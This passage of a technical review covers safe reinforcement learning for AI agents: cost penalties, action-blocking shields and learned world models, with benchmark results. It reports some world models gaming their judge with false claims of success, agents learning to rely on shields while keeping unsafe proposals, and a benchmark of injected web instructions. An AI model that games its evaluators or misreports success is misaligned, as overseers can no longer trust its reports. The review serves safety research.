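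Girgis and colleagues tested the two orders on a driving benchmark, with a model of 3 billion parameters and a target of 99 per cent compliance for each of three rules. Separate rescaling raised the overall score on real scenes from 0.743 to 0.774, but compliance remained below the target for avoiding collisions (95.7 per cent) and staying on the drivable area (92.8 per cent). A simpler approach, which set the reward to zero after any violation, scored 0.612. It gave the model no credit for partial improvement, so the model had less to learn from.

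In a grid world with a 1 per cent budget for stepping on lava, separate rescaling let the violation rate rise towards the budget, while the other order kept it near zero. Girgis and colleagues prefer separate rescaling because the multiplier works as intended, but a designer concerned with irreversible actions would prefer the near-zero rate.

In SafeDojo's main test, a simulated arm moved household objects around obstacles. On the type of layout used in training, SafeDojo completed the task without a collision in 53.25 per cent of attempts, compared with 45 per cent for SafeVLA, which has a cost budget but no world model, and 39 per cent for the policy before reinforcement learning. On a different type of layout, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly equal, at 49.62 and 49.5 per cent. On real robots, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching an obstacle, compared with 18 for SafeVLA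 and 11 for WoVR, which trains in a world model but without a cost.

SafeDojo's closest test against a plain fixed penalty is much less favourable. On a single task, safe success was 46 per cent with λ frozen at 0.3 and 48 per cent when λ could change, a difference of one attempt if each figure comes from 50 attempts. Overall success was 68 per cent with λ frozen and 60 per cent when it could change. Removing the contact predictor lowered safe success more, to 38 per cent, so predicting the cost mattered more here than adjusting the multiplier.

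The starting value of λ also mattered a great deal. Safe success on the same task was 38 per cent when λ started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so λ had little time to adapt. Designers may therefore still have to choose a penalty by hand, as the starting value.

The best policy for this task had an average predicted cost of 0.101 in the world model, about half the budget, but it touched an obstacle in 28 per cent of attempts in the simulator. Predicted cost and collision rate measure different things, so a designer cannot read a predicted cost of 0.1 as one accident in ten attempts.

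For each group of four tasks, the contact predictor and world model learned from 1,500 recorded simulator runs, 750 of which included collisions. *SafeDojo* compares those 750 with the 4,282 unsafe runs that one SafeVLA policy accumulated in training. None of these runs took place on a real robot. A similar method for servers would need hundreds of recorded accidents, which disposable copies of the servers could provide.

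### A language-model agent that has to refer patients

In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested constrained training on a language-model agent that acts as a general practitioner. The benchmark has 2,428 cases from real consultations, which two senior physicians checked. At each turn, the agent can question or examine the patient, order a test, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Another language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, confused or forgetful.

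The agent earns reward for correct diagnosis, treatment and management. It incurs a safety cost for treating a patient who needs a specialist or referring one a general practitioner should treat. In one case, a patient had bloody stools and an irregular rectal mass. The untrained agent diagnosed cancer and treated it locally, while the agent trained with the constraint referred the patient urgently. Missing such a referral can do permanent harm, because the disease may progress before anyone corrects the mistake.

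The baseline was Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained one copy with ordinary GRPO, which combined everything into a single reward, and another with the constrained method of Girgis and colleagues. The test set had 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who did not.

| Result | Qwen2.5 | Ordinary GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
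| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |

The constrained agent missed 165 of the 201 required referrals, compared with 168 for ordinary GRPO and 180 for the untrained model. The three-patient difference between the two training methods could easily be due to chance. The constrained agent also made fewer unnecessary referrals than ordinary GRPO, so it did not reduce missed referrals simply by referring everyone.

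The benchmark checked each decision to treat or refer against the recorded correct answer, so a poor cost predictor cannot explain the failure. One possible cause is that Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier, λ, at 6 to keep training stable. If λ reaches the cap, it becomes a fixed penalty, however far the agent is over budget. Another possible cause is the agent's limited medical judgement, since a larger penalty does not help an agent that cannot tell which patients are at risk. Without any training on the benchmark, GPT-5.4 missed 51.2 per cent of referrals and Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3 per cent, although Kimi also referred 71.8 per cent of the patients it should have treated.

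### Why an average is not enough

Even an agent that stays within its budget can do serious damage. At a rate of one wrongful deletion per thousand tasks, ten million tasks would produce about ten thousand wrongful deletions. A small company that gives its agent five tasks a day would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one within a year. If that deletion destroys the company's only database, the thousands of tasks that went well don't restore it, whereas a robot that brushes against a wall can do better in the next episode.

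A budget also lets the agent choose where to use its permitted violations, and the policy that earns the most reward uses them where they save the most effort. If the careful route is longest on large servers, the agent will delete backups there, where deletion may do the most damage. The designer can make the cost proportional to the damage, but then has to estimate the damage in advance.

Training methods for chat models limit average cost partly because a limit on every response is hard to enforce. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts with a constraint on every response and relaxes it to a limit on expected cost for this reason. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a model that met such a limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe, because the negative costs of safe responses cancelled out the positive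 costs of unsafe ones. A designer can prevent this by keeping every cost at or above zero, as in the disk example, but harmless tasks still lower the average.

One response is to set the budget close to zero, but this can work badly. With PPO-Lagrangian, cutting the budget from 25 to 2 lowered the reward on all four tasks in the table and raised the actual cost on two of them. A budget of exactly zero also violates the Slater condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The multiplier can then never fall, so a single false alarm from the world model raises the penalty permanently.

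Very small budgets are also hard to check. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent deletes fewer than one backup per million tasks, a designer needs about three million test tasks without a deletion. A world model can easily simulate that many, but the result is only as reliable as the model's predictions of such deletions.

Another reply is to limit the average cost of the worst cases instead of the average over all cases. A designer could set a budget for the 1 per cent of tasks with the highest cost. If each task's cost is either 0 or 1 and violations are rarer than 1 per cent, this is the same as making the original budget a hundred times as strict. When violations differ in size, it does more than tighten the budget, because the agent cannot offset one enormous loss with many small savings. However, the agent gives up reward on ordinary tasks, and the software has to estimate the cost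 from the small fraction of rollouts with the worst outcomes.

Limits can also apply to each state separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a different multiplier for each state, so good behaviour in one state cannot offset a violation in another. The network can wrongly extend a high penalty to safe states near a hazard. For example, an agent on a server might learn to avoid every folder with a name similar to the backup folder's. The network also makes the swings in the multiplier worse, although the paper proposes a way to dampen them.

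*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the ordinary constraint with a probabilistic one. This can protect against a policy that looked safe only because its test sample was lucky. But a designer who is highly confident that the deletion rate is below one in a thousand should still expect deletions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, on the grounds that a changing multiplier makes training unstable and satisfies the constraint only on average. This means the designer once again has to choose the size of the penalty.

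*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, concludes that constrained policies need protection while they run because they may still propose unsafe actions. A hard block can provide this protection, but it sometimes stops an action that the user wanted.

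## Shields that block actions judged unsafe

A shield blocks or replaces an agent's proposed actions when they look unsafe, whereas a penalty makes the agent less likely to propose them. A shield's risk recall is the share of dangerous actions it flags. If a company's agents have been trained with a penalty but still issue ten destructive commands a day, a shield with 95 per cent risk recall would let through about one every two days. Under strict assumptions, a designer can build a shield with 100 per cent risk recall.

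### A shield worked out in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute such a shield before training starts. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. The agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open the valve, but the tank must never overflow or run dry.

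The designer supplies a rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with symbols for "always" and "at the next step". For the tank, the rule requires the water level to stay between the limits at all times and the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The simplified model, called an abstraction, tracks only what the rule depends on. It includes the possible changes in the water level, but not their probabilities or any information about energy.

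Software then treats the problem as a game. In each turn, the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The software solves the game by elimination:

1. It removes every state that breaks the rule.
2. It removes every state from which the environment can force the agent into a removed state, whatever the agent does.
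3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

Steps 2 and 3 find the irrecoverable states. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of the remaining states. The tank's game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The designer doesn't have to work out the 93-litre limit. The solution also has no horizon, because the elimination continues until it has covered delays of any length.

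A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield better suits an agent that writes commands, because nobody can list every safe command in advance. A preemptive shield could still withdraw whole tools, for example by hiding the payment tool until the user has approved a payee.

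Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the submarine game Seaquest. The shielded agents never broke their rules, but the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Most shielded agents also learned faster, although the shield made no difference to the score in Seaquest.

### What the guarantee rests on

The abstraction must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield stops restricting the agent. If a designer had built a shield for PocketOS from an abstraction that treated a storage volume and its backups as independent, the shield would have allowed the agent to delete the volume, because in the abstraction the backups would have survived.

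A designer can avoid this by making the abstraction more cautious, but the shield then blocks more actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. But if the abstraction allows any script to delete any file, such a shield still blocks every script.

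The rule also has to cover every kind of harm that matters, and the shield has to observe the facts that the rule mentions. In a water tank, a gauge measures the water level. For a server, the rule might be that at least one restorable copy of the customer database always exists. A shield could enforce this rule with an abstraction that has only a few states, one for each number of copies. The hard part is determining how each command would change that number. Finally, the environment must start in a state from which the agent can always satisfy the rule, and the shield must stay on.

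### Shields that use a learned model

When nobody can write the abstraction, a shield can instead use a world model to look a limited number of steps ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes several such methods. Bounded prescience shielding searches for a safe path in a simulator of the environment. In the worst case it must try every sequence of actions, which takes a lot of computation even for five steps. Latent shielding replaces the simulator with a learned world model that predicts compressed states rather than full images, which makes looking 15 steps ahead practical.

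Goodall and Belardinelli's own method extends this to 30 steps. It trains a task policy, which only maximises reward, and a backup policy, which only minimises cost. Before each real action, the shield uses the world model to sample rollouts of the task policy taking that action and continuing. Each rollout covers 15 steps, and a cost critic estimates the cost beyond them. A rollout passes if its total discounted cost is lower than that of a single violation at step 30. If enough rollouts pass, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

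The number of rollouts, m, determines how accurate the estimate is. If the rollouts came from the real environment, the share without a violation would be within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For rollouts from a learned model, the requirement is four times as large:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

The model's one-step predictions must also be accurate. For a guarantee over n steps, the predicted and real probabilities of the next state may differ by at most ε/n in every state.

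To keep the risk of a violation below a limit Δ, the share of safe rollouts must be at least 1 − Δ + ε. Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1, ε to 0.09 and the number of rollouts, m, to 512. The threshold is therefore 0.99, which requires at least 507 safe rollouts. The formula for learned models gives only about 75 per cent confidence with 512 rollouts, and 95 per cent would require 911. Over 30 steps, the model's one-step error must be no more than 0.003.

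Even when all these conditions hold, an action that passes may carry a 10 per cent risk of a violation within 30 steps, which is far too high for deleting a database. With a risk limit of 0.1 per cent and ε at 0.0009, the formula requires about 9 million rollouts for 95 per cent confidence. A statistical test designed for rare events would need only about 3,000 rollouts, provided all of them were safe, but neither method can detect an accident that the world model cannot predict, however many rollouts it uses.

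The game determines whether the agent could still avoid a violation after the action, whereas this shield's sampled rollouts estimate whether the agent's current policy would avoid one. The shield may therefore block a harmless action because the agent would probably make a mistake ten steps later. It can also switch to the backup policy too late, because it never checks whether that policy can still prevent the violation.

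Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with a Lagrangian penalty on five Atari games. All three agents in the table used the same kind of world model and trained for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations with no protection | Violations with the penalty | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
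| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent had the fewest violations in every game, and its best scores matched or exceeded those of the other two agents. The comparison is limited because each agent trained only once and the penalty may have needed separate tuning for each game. The shielded agent still committed tens of thousands of violations in most games, partly because the world model, the critic and the backup policy all start untrained. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the method to continuous environments.

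### Checking actions written in text

A shield for a language-model agent has to turn text into something it can check. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, stays closest to the original construction. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then records the agent at work and counts how often each combination of facts follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, so that transition has a probability of about 17 per cent.

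The software uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the shield either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The agent can ignore the warning, so it is not strictly a block. Wang and Wei tested both responses on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

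| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks but allowed more than five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping did. Checks are fast because the software can calculate the probability for each state in advance. With 32 states, looking up a probability took less than 50 milliseconds, while calculating it from scratch took about 430 milliseconds.

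ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 recordings. To guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that a chain's probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones, it would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 recordings per task. Even that guarantee would not cover facts the expert left out. A chain that records whether a backup exists, but not whether anyone has tested it, gives the same risk for a working backup and a corrupt one. The chain also describes one agent's behaviour, so retraining the agent makes the chain out of date.

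SafePred, the predictive guardrail for computer-using agents, uses a language model as its world model and has it write predictions in words, so it does not rely on hand-picked facts. The model receives the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the next screen and later effects, and lists any policies the action would break. A fixed rule converts this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

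In one case, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" at an administrator prompt. SafePred predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After receiving this explanation, the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real password.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On 100 computer tasks from OS-Harm, it raised policy compliance from 87 to 99 per cent and task completion from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, which tests whether web agents obey malicious instructions hidden in pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent. The explanations seem to help agents finish their work as well as avoid harm. SafePred nearly doubled token use and roughly tripled latency on OS-Harm.

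There is little evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unprotected agent complied with the policies in 41 of them, so SafePred's improvement on delayed harm comes from three tasks.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for each check by using a small recurrent network as the world model, which does not have to reread the whole history or generate text. A frozen language model first converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. The network combines these with its running summary of earlier steps and predicts a compressed version of the next state. From this prediction it calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up.

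The second score is trained on the steps just before an accident. The target is 1 for the last step before the accident, about 0.51 for the step before that, and about 0.26 for the one before that. At run time, the software averages this score over recent steps and combines it with the score for immediate danger. It blocks the action if the immediate danger is high, holds it if the combined risk is high, and otherwise lets it pass. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using recordings of safe behaviour, to limit false alarms.

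They trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a set of recorded runs in which risk builds up gradually, and then tested it on four benchmarks without changing the thresholds:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard performs much better on the kind of data it was trained on. Its flags can also come too late, since a flag counts even after the dangerous step. DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8 per cent on ASSE-Security. Predicting the next state helped. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead, the system flagged 25.4 per cent of safe ASSE-Security runs, up from 9.8 per cent, and slightly fewer unsafe ones.

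The average check took 25 milliseconds. In the same tests, SafePred took between 7 and 20 seconds per check, which would add at least 12 minutes to a run of 100 steps. It also flagged only 37 per cent of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs, and 44.4 per cent of the safe ones. SafePred did much better in its own tests, but those measured how agents behaved after receiving its explanations, not how well it classified recorded runs.

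Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent and simulated tools. Of 48 dangerous cases, 9 ended safely without a shield and 35 with DreamGuard. The agent completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks without a shield and 47 with DreamGuard. The closest competitor, TS-Guard, did equally well on harmless tasks and kept 32 of the dangerous cases safe, three fewer than DreamGuard.

### Refusing an action or replacing it

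DreamGuard can block an action but does not suggest another. Blocking is often harmless on a server, where the files stay as they are until the agent proposes something else, but it does not help a car that is about to hit an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore trained a shield called ReGuard that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one.

ReGuard adapts a method from control theory. The designer defines a safety margin, which is positive while the agent is safe and negative after a failure. The margin could be a car's distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, or a shopping agent's budget minus the total price of its cart. ReGuard reads a text description of the situation z and estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent takes action a and then does everything it can to stay safe. ReGuard allows the action if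 Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

To learn these values, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters in a simulator. Let ℓ be the margin in the state that follows the action, and let z′ and a′ be the next situation and action. The training target is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, max Q(z′, a′))

The minimum keeps the worst margin on the path, and the maximum assumes the best available recovery. An ordinary return would add the margins, so a long safe drive could make up for a crash at the end. This target prevents that, apart from a small effect of discounting.

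The shopping test shows how an agent can reach an irrecoverable state through steps that look harmless. A cart contains seven items with a total price of $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. In one run, an unprotected Llama agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It had two removals left, but the two cheapest items still in the cart cost $16.99 and $34.00, a total of $50.99. The third removal had made it impossible to meet the budget, although the agent had not yet checked out over budget. With ReGuard, the agent kept the items costing $16.99 and $23.95, for a total of $40.94.

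ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before this training. GPT-4o, a stronger model, matched the trained shield's seven without any special training.

The driving test was harder for general-purpose models. The agent was given a description of the car's position and nearby obstacles, then chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard chose every action, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A version given the car's exact position and direct control of the steering reached 85.2 per cent. ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover, identifying only 56 per cent of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

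Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a shield for three Llama agents of different sizes, and all three succeeded more often. A conventional guard that only detected danger and stopped had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act. Adding a separate recovery policy to that guard barely helped, because the guard had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, when steering could no longer prevent it. A shield therefore has to detect danger while its fallback can still work, which is why ReGuard learns detection and recovery together.

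In a further test, the shield could only advise a simulated human driver. With ReGuard, the driver reached the goal in 64.2 per cent of runs, up from 44.9 per cent. When the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, the success rate with ReGuard was 41.6 per cent, up from 26.4 per cent.

The simulator is the main obstacle to using ReGuard for irreversible actions on a server, because ReGuard needs many simulated failures and a margin that shrinks as danger approaches. A budget provides such a margin, but the number of copies of a file may go from one to zero in a single step. The replacement action must also be one the user would accept. Users would usually accept a different steering command but may object to deleting a different file, so the best replacement on a server may be a read-only command or a question to the user.

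### Training an agent behind a shield

A shield can prevent accidents during and after training by blocking flagged actions before they reach the live system. But an agent trained with a shield may learn to rely on it.

In the disk example, the careful route takes three commands and earns a return of 0.81. If the shield replaces every proposal to delete the backup with the next command of the careful route, an agent that always proposes the deletion also earns 0.81. Training on reward therefore doesn't discourage the proposal, and the agent will delete the backup if someone removes the shield. A shield that only refuses the deletion discourages it slightly, because the refused command wastes a step and lowers the return to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

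Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to assign reward when a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action. The training software can credit the unsafe proposal with the reward that the substitute earned, in which case the best policy may include unsafe proposals. Or it can penalise the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid the action without ever carrying it out. In the disk example, a penalty of 0.05 for each blocked proposal lowers the return from always proposing the deletion to about 0.67. This small penalty is enough because the shield already prevents the agent from earning the full reward for deleting the backup. Without a shield, the penalty would have to exceed 0.19.

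The shield has to stay on whether or not blocked proposals are penalised, because, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, unsafe actions may remain in the final policy. Their experiments give mixed evidence on how the penalty affects ordinary performance. In the smaller grid world, an agent with a shield and penalties reached the highest reward, while one with large penalties and no shield did not. In the larger grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalties found the best path. The experiments measured the shielded agents' reward with the shield in place and did not test how they would behave without it.

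In Goodall and Belardinelli's method, the task policy learns only from reward, and a separate policy learns to avoid violations. Nothing in the task policy's training discourages a dangerous shortcut, so the method relies by design on the shield to block unsafe actions. ProbGuard, SafePred, DreamGuard and ReGuard do not change the weights of the agent they protect, so their results do not show what an agent would learn if it were trained with them in place.

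The usual way of training language-model agents makes them more likely to rely on a shield. If each rollout receives a single reward for success, an agent may propose deleting a backup, be blocked, finish the task more carefully and still earn the full reward. The update then makes every action in the rollout more likely, including the blocked proposal. The training software could leave the blocked proposal out of the update to avoid reinforcing it, or penalise it separately to discourage it.

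Penalising an agent for blocked proposals teaches it the shield's mistakes. If the shield wrongly blocks the deletion of old logs, the agent learns to leave old logs alone, and it may keep doing so after someone corrects the shield. If the shield fails to recognise a destructive command, the agent receives no penalty for it. Using the same predictor for the penalty and the shield therefore gives little protection against the dangers that predictor misses. A designer could use a separate predictor for each, or add a fixed rule, such as a delay before any deletion takes effect.

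A designer can test whether an agent has learned to avoid unsafe actions by running it with the shield off in a disposable copy of the environment and counting the destructive commands. Counting blocked actions with the shield on is a less direct measure, because the number falls both when the agent becomes safer and when it shifts to dangerous actions that the shield does not recognise.

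## Text-based and physical world models compared

Penalties and learned shields both depend on the accuracy of the world model. After training on enough recordings, language models predict small text games almost perfectly, but they are less reliable on terminals and online shops, where much of the state is hidden. Physical world models can now guide a robot arm through short movements. Researchers measure text-based and physical models too differently to tell from the scores which is more accurate, so comparing the environments is more useful. In many digital environments, a designer can also run an action in a copy of the environment instead of predicting its result.

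### How well language models predict the next response

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to simulate five text environments: ALFWorld (a house), SciWorld (a science laboratory), TextWorld (generated adventure games), WebShop (an online shop) and StableToolBench (the responses of many online tools). GPT-4o's attempts at tasks, including failures, provided 40,000 recorded runs for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop. StableToolBench provided 160,000 single tool calls. From these records, the models learned to generate the environment's next response to an action.

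Exact-match accuracy tests one prediction at a time. The world model receives the real history of a task and the agent's next action, then predicts the text of the response and whether the task is now complete. The prediction is correct only if the text matches the real response exactly and the completion status is also right.

The consistency ratio tests a world model on whole tasks. An agent attempts a task inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. In WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4 per cent of tasks directly, but only 16.5 per cent of its runs from the world model succeeded on replay, so the ratio was 0.56.

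| Environment | Exact match, trained 7B model | Exact match, best prompted model | Consistency ratio, trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 77.0% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 73.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 49.1% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 66.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | 0% | – |

The trained model is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and its ratios are averages over seven agents. The prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw three examples but had no special training. StableToolBench has no ratio because each of its tasks is a single call.

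Exact match understates accuracy when the same result can be worded in several ways. TextWorld can describe one room in different words, so a correct prediction may not match. The ratio of 0.92 suggests that most mismatches did not affect the task. For StableToolBench, Li and colleagues also measured word overlap between the predicted and real responses, and the score was 79 per cent. Word overlap can overstate accuracy, since "payment accepted" and "payment rejected" share half their words.

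The wording of the game's responses also explains part of the gap between trained and prompted models. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35.1 per cent on ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 45.2 per cent. Three examples raised GPT-5's score to 67.1 per cent, probably because they showed it this wording.

But prompted models also get the rules wrong. Long and colleagues tested one on ALFWorld with an agent that succeeded in 93 per cent of tasks in the real game. Inside the prompted model it succeeded in 97 per cent, but only 3 per cent of those runs worked when replayed in the real game, a ratio of 0.03. In one run, the agent typed a "put" command that ALFWorld doesn't support. The prompted model responded as if the object had moved, and the rest of the run depended on this mistake. The ratio rose to 0.91 with Trace2Env, their system for tracking the state, using a reference compiled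 from 40 old runs. An agent that practises on a server simulated by prompting alone could learn to delete files and recover them with a command that doesn't exist.

These results partly support an earlier, more pessimistic study. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) concluded that ready-made language models were unreliable simulators of text games.

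The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld depended on information that the agent did not have. Li and colleagues gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards and drawers. The equivalent for a server would be a complete list of files, permissions, running programs and backups. The world model had no such description in the other three environments, and its exact-match scores there were roughly 20 to 50 points lower, although those environments differ in other ways too.

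Real observations can supply some of the missing information. The main difficulty in WebShop was predicting search results. When rollouts began with real results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Searching a shop changes nothing, so an agent can safely run real searches. Similarly, a server agent could list the files and check the backups on the live system, then use the world model only to predict what the deletion would do.

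Accuracy also falls when an agent behaves differently from the one that produced the training data. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent than GPT-4o, had a ratio of 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop, though it completed so few WebShop tasks that the WebShop figure may be mostly noise. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues trained one world model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the ratio was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. Training with penalties changes the agent's behaviour at each update, so a world model trained on the agent's earlier behaviour can become less accurate.

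More open-ended environments need more training data. In the three games, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 7 billion. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 runs in WebShop, and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. In ALFWorld, the trained models also worked well with layouts and types of room that were not in their training data.

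Neither measure is designed to detect accidents. Suppose success means getting a disk below 80 per cent full, and an agent does this by deleting a backup. The run succeeds in the world model and again on replay, so the consistency ratio can be 1 even if the world model never predicts that the backup is gone.

### Terminals and other working software

The environments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* are closer to those that agents use at work. They include terminals, web browsers, Android phones, desktop computers, code repositories, web search and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to other software. Screens appear as text descriptions of their buttons, fields and other elements.

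Training had three stages. The models first learned from recorded interactions and from documents on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because simulating a hospital's records system, for example, requires some medical knowledge. They then learned from 7,094 worked examples to reason about an action before predicting its result. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that another language model judged close to the real output. Where automatic checks were available, they supplied a tenth of the reward.

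The models learned to exploit the judge by adding claims of success to their predictions, for example that an operation had completed with every field filled in correctly. The Qwen Team reduced this with the automatic checks and stricter instructions for the judge. False reports of success are particularly harmful in a world model that has to predict accidents, because they can hide a failed backup or a lost file.

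In the accompanying test, AgentWorldBench, a model makes 2,170 predictions. GPT-5.2 compares each one with the real output and marks it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Computed results must match exactly, but timestamps only have to look plausible. The final score is the average mark rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58 per cent of the predictions were correct.

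Long and colleagues later ran the same test on newer models, so the terminal scores can be compared:

| World model | Judge's score on terminals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Trace2Env | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Trace2Env | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 59.2 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger model | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5, same size but without this training | 55.3 |
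| GPT-5.4, prompted | 53.7 |

The three-stage training raised the larger model's terminal score by 2.4 points and the smaller model's by 7.8. Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 9.7 points without changing its weights, using a reference built from 20 recorded terminal runs. A capable language model already has much of the general knowledge it needs, so examples from a specific environment and a way to track that environment's state can help a lot.

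Scores vary widely between kinds of software. Qwen-AgentWorld scored 68.5 on code repositories but only 37.8 on web search, where results depend on the web's constantly changing content. Long and colleagues also tested three small business systems: a diet planner, an online retailer and an employee-benefits portal. Prompted GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 77 and 89 on these, and Trace2Env raised the range to between 85 and 98. These systems were written for testing and had only 10 to 20 possible actions each, whereas a terminal accepts almost any text as a command.

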